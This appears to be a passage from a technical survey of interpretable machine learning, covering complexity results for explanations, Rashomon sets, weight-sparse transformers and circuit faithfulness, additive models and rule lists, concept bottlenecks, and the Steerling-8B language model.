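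Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a perceptron because its inputs don't interact. Suppose it gives 5 points for no missed payments, 2 for a steady job and 1 for owning a home, and approves applicants with at least 5 points. For an applicant who has all three, the answer about missed payments alone guarantees approval. An algorithm can find such a reason by taking the inputs in order of weight until the rest can no longer change the result. In a multi-layer network, inputs can interact in any way, and directly checking a reason that leaves 100 yes-or-no answers open would mean considering about $10^{30}$ combinations.

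No kind of model does best on every question. Perceptrons do better than decision diagrams on sufficient reasons and worse on counting, so whether linear models are more interpretable than trees depends on what the reader wants to know. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability. Their results also describe how computation grows with the size of the model, which favors trees because trees can be very large. A decision tree for forty-bit parity has about a trillion leaves, so even a method that is efficient relative to the tree's size is little help.

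Circuits raise similar problems. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that even "the smallest circuit" has several meanings. Their example adapts easily to a lender. Let $M$ be 1 if an applicant missed a payment and $P$ be 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode. The model has six components, with the values

$$M,\quad P,\quad P,\quad P \oplus M,\quad P \oplus M,\quad 0$$

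where $P \oplus M$ is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. It refuses the loan if the parity of the six values is 1. The postcode cancels out, so the decision always equals $M$. A circuit is faithful here if the parity of its own components always equals $M$ too.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example (component numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
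| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | 1 |

An auditor who found the circuit with components 2 and 4 would report that the model combines the postcode with something else. An auditor who found the circuit with component 1 would report that the model uses only missed payments. Both circuits reproduce every decision, and neither would do so if any part of it were removed.

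Stronger guarantees take more computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced the notion of a quasi-minimal circuit. The number of faithfulness checks needed to find one grows with the logarithm of the number of components, so 1,000 components take about ten checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of a million. Trying every subset would guarantee the smallest circuit, but 1,000 components have about $10^{301}$ subsets. Each check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues, for example, use formal verification to prove that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs. They tested their method on standard vision networks, not on large language models.

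Approximation may not make circuits easier to understand. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue that understanding circuits is intrinsically hard, even without the practical obstacles researchers face, and prove that the task cannot be approximated efficiently.

These results concern the worst case. Some networks or behaviours could still have circuits that are easy to find, and training might produce more of them. The results also concern the search for an explanation after training. A designer who builds a model from parts with known roles may not need that search, although finding the best readable model can also be NP-hard.

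### When a simple model is likely to exist

The results so far ask what a readable model can represent or how hard it is to explain. A builder usually cares about one dataset, on which a simple model may do as well as a complex one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain when this is likely. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, they define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss on the training data is within $\theta$ of the best:

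$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the loss and $\hat f$ is the best model. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set.

Suppose a class has 100,000 models, 1% of them are nearly as good as the best, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. The chance that none of $k$ simple models is in that 1% is about $0.99^k$, which falls to 1% at $k = 459$. Semenova and colleagues give a figure of 526, which also allows for unrepresentative training data. If only 0.1% of the models are that good, their figure rises to 5,156.

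Simple models are not really a random sample, as the team acknowledges. Their more realistic theorem replaces that assumption with three conditions:

- The loss is smooth: if two models differ by $\delta$, their losses differ by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$.
- The simple class covers the complex one, so that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance $\delta$.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain many models that lie more than $2\delta$ apart.

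The role of the first two conditions is easy to see. Some simple model $f_1$ lies within $\delta$ of the best complex model, so

$$\hat L(f_1) \le \hat L(\hat f) + K\delta$$

and $f_1$ belongs to the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta \le \theta$. The size of the set then determines how many different simple models the theorem guarantees. This matters to a builder who also wants the model to be fair, or to use only certain inputs.

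Parity is an example where the cover fails. A decision tree that reads at most nine bits of a ten-bit string predicts the string's parity correctly on exactly half of all strings, however its leaves are labeled. All such trees are equally accurate, so the Rashomon ratio within their class is 100%, but none is better than guessing. A high ratio is useful only if the best model is good and the simple class contains a model close to it.

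Semenova and colleagues say that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard learning methods on the data. If very different methods reach similar test scores, the Rashomon set may be large and searching for a readable model is probably worthwhile. They also compared decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, on 52 public datasets. In every case, larger models reduced the error at first but brought little further gain beyond some point, so a builder could stop near that point.

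In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how practitioners train models. They suggest this is one reason simple models often match complex ones in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. If many loan defaults follow illnesses or job losses that can't be predicted from an application form, a more expressive model will do little better on those cases.

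Language is probably a much less favourable case. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store facts about people whose names appear less than about once in a million words. Each fact reduces the loss only slightly, but there are very many of them, and a short list of rules would have to omit nearly all of them.

### Which costs are necessary

The counting argument behind Adler and Shavit's bound doesn't depend on the model being a neural network. A rule list or a program that could express any permutation of a million features would also need 18.5 million bits for a typical one, which is over a thousand pages of text. No person could simulate that in a reasonable time, so a model that holds this much arbitrary information can't reach the highest grade of interpretability, whatever language it is written in. It can still reach the next grade, because a person can look up one entry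 in a thousand-page table and understand it.

Parity also makes explanations of individual answers unavoidably long, whatever the size of the model. Since every bit can change the answer, the smallest sufficient reason for any answer is the whole input. Even someone who completely understands the three-line program has no short reason for a particular result.

The exponential size of the parity tree, by contrast, comes from using a tree, and the million neurons require so much computation because each feature has its own neuron and the hardware also processes the zeros. The hardness results mainly concern people who explain a model after training it. They don't rule out a large language model whose parts each have a meaning, but they also don't show that training can find one at an acceptable loss.

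## Training a sparse transformer whose circuits can be read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have made the most direct measurement of how much capability a language model loses when it is made readable. In November 2025 they published a family of small transformers whose weights are nearly all zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They compared the circuit size and text prediction of these weight-sparse models with those of dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero.

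### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have eight layers and vectors of width 2,048. They learned from Python code that other OpenAI models had written. Training repeats three steps:

1. The optimiser makes an ordinary update to every weight, including those currently at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
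3. The program gradually lowers the share it keeps, from all the weights at the start to the target share halfway through training. In the sparsest models, the target is about 1 in 1,000.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. The team also allowed only one in four activations to be nonzero. One part of the model, a table of which tokens tend to follow which, stays dense. People can read this table directly, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store the same information.

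The shortage of weights discourages superposition. A model that spreads a concept over 50 entries of a vector needs about 50 weights to write it and 50 more for each neuron that reads it. If the concept has its own entry, one weight is enough in each case.

### Counting the edges of a circuit

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it chooses between a single and a double quote to end a string. In another, it chooses between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, and the correct choice depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

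For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the running total. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads one entry and writes one entry is therefore a circuit with 3 nodes and 2 edges. The program gives each node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 to keep the node and 0 to freeze it at its average activation, and minimises

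$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(m) + c\sum_i m_i$$

The constant $c$ sets how much a node must reduce the task loss to be kept. The team set the target loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They then counted the edges between the remaining nodes and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Suppose the text so far is `print("hello`. The model works out the closing quote as follows:

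1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another neuron classifies the quote, with a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote.
3. The same head uses the classifier as its value and copies it to the last position. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

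The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections to follow, the team thinks a researcher could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The description is slightly simpler than the model because it treats the last token's query as a constant. When the team tested this on the full training data, making the query constant raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing the query raised the loss by 0.000147, so the simplification preserves about 82% of the query's effect. Some of the nodes also respond to things outside this task.

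### A circuit that counts brackets

The bracket counter must end an ordinary list with "]" and a list inside another list with "]]". Its averaged signal depends on how common opening brackets are:

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens so far}}$$

A later head acts as a threshold and predicts "]]" only if the signal is strong enough.

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. In 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.10 and a flat list with one gives 0.05, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its signal falls to 0.05, so the model closes it as if it were flat. This error occurs in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit. The description also implies that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and the team produced this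 error too.

The team's diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit itself is more complicated. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 59 components with another 1,217 edges, and the team merged parts that seemed to do the same job. The team expects this circuit would be difficult to trace without task data.

The team chose tasks that looked simple and worked out three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. The circuits for harder tasks are probably less clear.

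### What the sparse models give up

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. They were also necessary, since disabling a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task.

At a fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but prediction worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Training on more data improved prediction but generally made circuits larger.

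The sparsest model isn't the most readable by every measure. The team also tested whether they could reduce each node's value to on or off, which would make the node easier to describe. This tended to work better in larger models but worse in sparser ones.

The main drawback is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. At that rate, an answer that costs one cent to generate would cost between one and ten dollars. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so a sparse model of equal capability would need at least

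$$100 \times 2 \times 10^{25} = 2 \times 10^{27}$$

operations, and $2 \times 10^{28}$ at the upper end. This extrapolates far beyond the tested range. The team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and nobody knows whether the multiple would grow or shrink in larger ones. Memory is a problem too. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights has ten billion entries in its matrices.

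The team doubts that anyone will train frontier models this way. They would rather build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so a sparse equivalent would need $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$, more than the estimate for GPT-4.

Barez and colleagues still list instability in training and difficulty in scaling as the method's main limitations.

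### Why hardware penalises scattered zeros

Graphics processors get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 of the 32,768 entries in a 128 × 256 block affect the result, but the processor still loads and multiplies all of them.

A program can skip the zeros by using the processor's ordinary cores, but these are much slower than its tensor cores. Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 of about 989 trillion operations per second on tensor cores and 60 trillion on the ordinary ones. Skipping zeros therefore has to eliminate about 94% of the arithmetic to break even. It also requires fetching numbers from scattered places in memory, which is slow. The team found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Their sparsest models meet that condition, so better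 software could make them run faster.

Training is harder to speed up. Each matrix requires three multiplications of about equal size: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and one to compute the update to the weights. The first two can skip zero weights, but the third can't, because its results are needed to decide whether any zeroed weight should return. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros. The team considers these problems solvable and suggests selecting the nonzero weights approximately or less often.

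Some processors support a compromise in which at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This regular pattern lets tensor cores skip work, but it can at most double their speed.

Special chips wouldn't remove the penalty either. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any number from memory to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a dense chip could use for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered weights can't match the efficiency of dense ones on any hardware.

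### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model might still be useful if it helped explain a dense one that is already in service. Gao and colleagues explored this by training a sparse model together with bridges, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. There is one bridge before each attention part and each MLP. Its encoder $f_i$ turns the dense activations $h_i^{\mathrm{d}}$ into sparse ones, and its decoder $g_i$ turns the sparse activations $h_i^{\mathrm{s}}$ back. One part of the training loss penalises poor translations:

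$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\mathrm{d}}),\, h_i^{\mathrm{s}}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\mathrm{s}}),\, h_i^{\mathrm{d}}\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Other loss terms use mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Mixed runs should give the same predictions as the dense model. A run could cross back and forth in a huge number of ways, so training uses only runs that cross once.

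The team then tested whether a change to one readable node in the sparse model would carry over to the dense model. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they found a node that represents the type of quote and calculated how its value would differ for a single quote. They translated this difference through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a similar test, they tried to make a line ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", which needs a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less.

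These preliminary results, from two tasks on a small model, suggest that the dense model represents the same facts as the sparse one, but not that it computes with them in the same way. Using bridges still requires compute-intensive sparse training. The team proposes reducing the compute by training the sparse model only on a narrow range of important text, such as examples of deception.

### Whether pruned circuits are faithful

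A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, while the third gave mixed results. The circuits also looked readable. But further tests gave reasons to doubt them:

- On a nonsense task, the model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.
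- Some nodes changed their meaning. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model the same node did not.
- Some circuits used the wrong rule. The model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model scored 81% when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the right rule. Many pruned circuits scored close to zero.

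One cause is the step that rescales each vector to a standard size. Removing nodes makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can then have the same effect as many. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach the same task loss were much larger.

Drori set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, though with averages even the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The bracket counter has stronger support than most because its description correctly predicted mistakes made by the complete model. Drori's results mainly undermine the pruning method and the precise figure of 16 that it produced,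 but they don't show that sparse training fails to make models more readable.

### Reading one weight at a time

A different test avoids choosing tasks or pruning circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They set one weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most.
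2. They show these places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short program, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".
3. They restore the weight only where a rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and measure the loss each time.

If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ applies, the share of the weight's effect that the rule recovers is

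$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A good rule recovers at least 75% of the effect and applies to no more than half of the text, and its opposite recovers at most 25% of the effect. In the study, a weight counts as robustly interpretable if its best rule reliably meets this standard on ten samples of new text. The table gives percentages of nonzero weights.

| Model | Share of weights at zero | Passed on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
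|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python | About 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | About 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | – | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | – | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and training data. By this measure, the sparse model's share of readable weights was about six times the other's. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, though the percentages changed by up to about 30 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the rates in its table.

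Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Some may have a clear role that these rules can't express, since a rule based on nearby tokens can't easily capture whether the text is inside an open string or refers to a person. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For one neuron that responds to numbers, the method found separate rules for different input weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. This detail would be hard to see from the neuron's activations alone.

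### Cheaper ways to get small circuits

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI team writes that the team accepted a "terrible cost" because setting most weights to zero is a simple way to be sure that a model's parts interact in only a few places. Other researchers have looked for more efficient ways to get small circuits.

Ordinary dense models may already contain some small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control how a dense model matches verbs to their subjects. Their method requires no extra training. But controlling a behaviour with 100 neurons is a weaker result than explaining one with 9 edges, because each neuron in a dense model can have thousands of connections.

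Removing weights from a finished model may not make its circuits simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and then retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits behind individual decisions were slightly larger. They contained about 15% of the nodes, or some 11,000, in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

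This suggests caution about the 16-fold reduction, which also counts edges in models that have fewer of them. But Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. Zhang's models were also much less sparse than OpenAI's and became sparse only after learning their task, so they may have kept the tangled methods of the dense original.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, leave the dense model as it is and rewrite its weight matrices. They approximate a matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, chosen to minimise the error on activations $h$ that the model produces in use:

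$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with ten inputs and ten outputs has 20 edges but contributes to 100 entries of $W$, so a sparse product can imitate a dense matrix.

Fitting the two matrices took less than 1% of the data that rival methods needed for the same accuracy, and the resulting circuits generally had fewer edges. The largest model tested was Qwen3.5-27B, but the team replaced only one of its matrices. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, and had to fine-tune the result because the errors accumulated. The method avoids sparse training, but its circuits describe an approximation of the model.

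Another approach limits how many neurons are active at once and leaves the weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in small models trained on children's stories. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons but uses only the 8 most active for each token. A language model tested readability by describing what activated a neuron, then using that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so readability required eight times as many. Finding the 8 most active neurons still takes a full multiplication by the input weights.

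The team trained 35 models and fitted their loss with the formula

$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by the width of the model's vectors, and $K$ is the number that can be active. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider cancels this. That is far cheaper than 100 times the compute, but it achieves less. The neurons are readable one at a time, while their connections and the attention layers remain dense. The small circuits that the team found, typically of about 12 neurons, each explain a single prediction. The team found them by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's doubts about pruned circuits may apply here too. All 35 models have five layers and vectors of width 256, and the formula may not hold for larger ones.

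## Comparing other models built to be readable

Weight-sparse transformers keep the ordinary transformer's operations but restrict its weights. Other designs restrict how inputs can combine, which concepts an answer must pass through, or what a layer can do. These models range from a sum that a loan applicant can check by hand to an 8-billion-parameter language model in which only the last step is readable. Most published scores come from the people who built the models.

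### Additive models

Tabular data come in rows and columns, like a file of loan applications, and each column usually has a plain meaning. A generalised additive model gives every column its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome, $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the curve for input $x_i$. The function $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which it makes sense to add the curves' values. For a yes/no outcome with probability $p$, $g(p)$ is usually the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

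Suppose a lender's model of default has $b = -2.0$. For one applicant, a missed payment adds 0.9, an income of $30,000 adds 0.4, and six years in the same job subtract 0.3. The total is −1.0, so the probability of default is $1/(1+e^{1.0}) \approx 27\%$. If the curve for missed payments is −0.4 at zero, the same applicant with no missed payments would score −2.3, a probability of about 9%.

A reader can plot each curve and check any decision with a calculator. The curves are harder to interpret when two inputs are closely related. If income and rent rise together, training can shift part of the effect from one curve to the other with almost no change in the predictions, so neither curve reliably shows what would happen if that input alone changed.

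A plain additive model also can't express a rule such as "a low income matters only for large loans". A GA²M extends the additive model with a function $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for each selected pair of inputs, and a person can read each of these functions as a heat map. Rich Caruana and colleagues used a GA²M in 2015 on the pneumonia data in which asthma seemed to protect patients. The misleading term was visible in the model, and a doctor could delete it without retraining. The GA²M also ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), scoring about 0.86 against 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

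### How additive models compare with boosted trees and neural networks

Boosted trees are the strongest competing models on tabular data. They add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they generally outperform deep neural networks on such data.

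*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which ran CoGA²M, an additive model with pairwise terms, on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. CoGA²M ranked in the top third of about 30 methods and performed comparably to the leading boosted trees and neural networks. The model's developers ran the test themselves, and a rank doesn't show how large the gaps between methods are.

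A strictly additive version, without terms for pairs of inputs, did less well on the datasets the team tried. Terms that combined three inputs took far more computation and brought no significant improvement in early experiments. On these data, single inputs and pairs seem to capture most of what a model can learn.

The drawback of CoGA²M is a longer model to read, because it builds a term for every pair of inputs, and 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs. Each term can be plotted as a heat map, but hardly anyone would study all 1,225. Earlier GA²Ms screened for the pairs that mattered, which is closer to what a reader needs.

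Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how well models predict cases that differ from the training data. On each of 40 datasets, they used a search program to find a connected region that was hard to predict, removed it from the training data, and tested the models on it. CoGA²M's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The team credits the smoothness of CoGA²M's curves. That explanation needs some care, because the team set the formula's penalty for roughness to zero, so any smoothness has to come from the form of the curves. The test also covers only gaps in the data, not changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

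Outside reviewers reach a similar but more cautious view. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues' summary, a smaller benchmark by Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with five opaque ones on 20 datasets and also found that the additive models had competitive accuracy. The benchmark scored interpretability by six properties of a model's form, such as smoothness and sparsity, which do not measure whether people understand the model.

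### Rule lists and Rudin's claim

The bank's three loan rules form a rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Finding a good list is harder than reading one. A program called CORELS, published in 2017 by a team that included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy a rule must earn to be worth its place. With $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of cases. The program discards whole families of lists once it can show that none of them could beat the best found so far, and when it finishes, it has proved that no better list exists among the candidate rules.

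Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On records from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and both were right only about two-thirds of the time.

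In 2019 Rudin drew on results like this to call it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argued that for high-stakes decisions people should build a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one. Part of her argument is that a readable model helps its builder find and fix errors in the data, which improves the next model. By this reasoning, interpretability can raise accuracy over several rounds even if it lowers accuracy slightly in each.

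Her claim covers only structured data with meaningful inputs, where simple and complex methods often score about the same once someone has prepared the data well. The large benchmarks support it, at least for additive models with pairwise interactions, and the Rashomon-set argument gives a reason to expect it. The arrest data fit the finding about noise, since a more expressive model has little left to gain when chance decides so many cases.

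None of this evidence carries over to language or images. An additive model over word counts gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score, and a single pixel means nothing until a model combines it with its neighbours. Decision trees have a related weakness because each split tests a single input. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* gives this as the reason trees fall behind neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

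Rudin's group extended the approach to images in 2019, with a network that compares patches of a picture to typical patches from its training set and explains its output as "this looks like that". The group reported that the readable version lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on bird photographs. But an opaque network still determines which patches count as similar. Critics showed in 2021 that compressing an image, a change people barely notice, could alter which patches the model treated as similar.

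### Concept bottlenecks and how information leaks past them

A concept bottleneck model tries to supply the meaningful inputs that images and text lack. One network turns the raw input $x$ into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second part predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = h(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

For a bird photograph, the concepts might be "red wing" or "hooked beak". A person can read the scores and, if $f$ is simple, follow how it turns them into the answer. An expert can also correct a score and see the prediction change. The network $h$, which does most of the computation, is as opaque as any other.

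Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who popularised concept bottleneck models in 2020, reported that the design reduced accuracy on one task but not on another. On knee X-rays, a model restricted to ten clinical concepts graded arthritis as accurately as an unrestricted network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model, which used 112 concepts, was wrong about 20% of the time, against about 17.5% for the unrestricted network. The ten concepts may cover everything that determines a knee grade, while some pairs of bird species probably differ in ways that the 112 concepts leave out.

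The concept scores may also carry information beyond the named concepts. Suppose a lender's model has a concept called "steady income", scored from 0 to 1. During training, the first part of the model could learn to give steady earners 0.91 in one postcode and 0.93 in another. A reader would take both scores to mean "steady income", but the second part could use the difference to refuse applicants from one of the postcodes. Researchers call this leakage. Training both parts together encourages it, because the extra information can improve the predictions.

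Rounding every score to 0 or 1 blocks this form of leakage, but it also removes information about the model's uncertainty. With many concepts, the rounded scores can still encode extra information, since 20 yes/no concepts have about a million combinations. A tester can check for leakage by training the second part on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores. If accuracy then falls sharply, the scores were probably carrying information beyond the concepts themselves.

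### Steerling-8B

A list of concepts fixed in advance restricts a language model even more, because no list covers everything a text may be about. Chung-En Sun and colleagues therefore added an unnamed channel beside the named concepts in their concept bottleneck language models, with extra training to discourage the channel from duplicating those concepts. For text classification, where a short list is enough, they reported accuracy competitive with opaque models.

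The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the American company Guide Labs released in February 2026. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs calls the model the first interpretable one that can trace any token to its context, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The model generates text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens instead of always writing the next one.

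Most of the model is an ordinary stack of attention and MLP layers. The difference comes at the end, where the model splits its final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = h_{\text{named}} + h_{\text{discovered}} + r$$

The named part uses about 33,000 concepts that an annotation program labeled in the training text. The discovered part uses about 100,000 more that the model learned on its own, and the residual $r$ is whatever neither part captured. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes how the model combines the two sets of concepts, removes their contribution from the vector to get $r$, and then adds $r$ back.

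If the removal is a plain subtraction, these last two steps cancel, and the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without them. The residual then plays the same role as the corrections in an attribution graph. It preserves capability, but it also lets information bypass the named concepts, which a strict bottleneck would prevent. How much of the output the named concepts explain therefore depends on how small training has made the residual.

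Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts, counting both named and discovered ones. The remainder, or residual, can still decide which token is chosen, even when it is small. Suppose the concepts give one token a score of 5.0 and another 5.1, while the residual adds 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The first token is chosen, 5.6 to 5.3. Concepts supply 89% of its score, but without the residual the second token would have been chosen. A more useful number would be how often removing the residual changes the chosen token.

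The discovered concepts have no names at first, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards, much as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some clear ones, including a concept for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken characters. The company says thousands of such concepts are easy to find, which leaves open how many of the 100,000 make sense to a person.

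A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection. Guide Labs appears to train the concept scores to match human labels, and training a model against the tool used to inspect it may produce a model that looks interpretable while something else determines its output. The model's structure partly answers this, because the concepts feed into the final step that produces the logits, and anyone with the weights can calculate each concept's effect on the output. But the labels may still be inaccurate. A score labelled "medical advice" might also respond to something else, and leakage of the "steady income" kind is as possible here as in a small model. Even with accurate labels, a reader learns which concepts led to a word, but not how dozens of opaque layers produced those concepts.

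*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's technical report, states that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size. If those models averaged 60, Steerling-8B would score at least about 54. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so some of the gap may come from shorter training rather than the concepts. Steerling-8B also differs from them in its diffusion method. A comparison with a dense model trained by the same method on the same 1.35 trillion tokens would better isolate the effect of the concepts.

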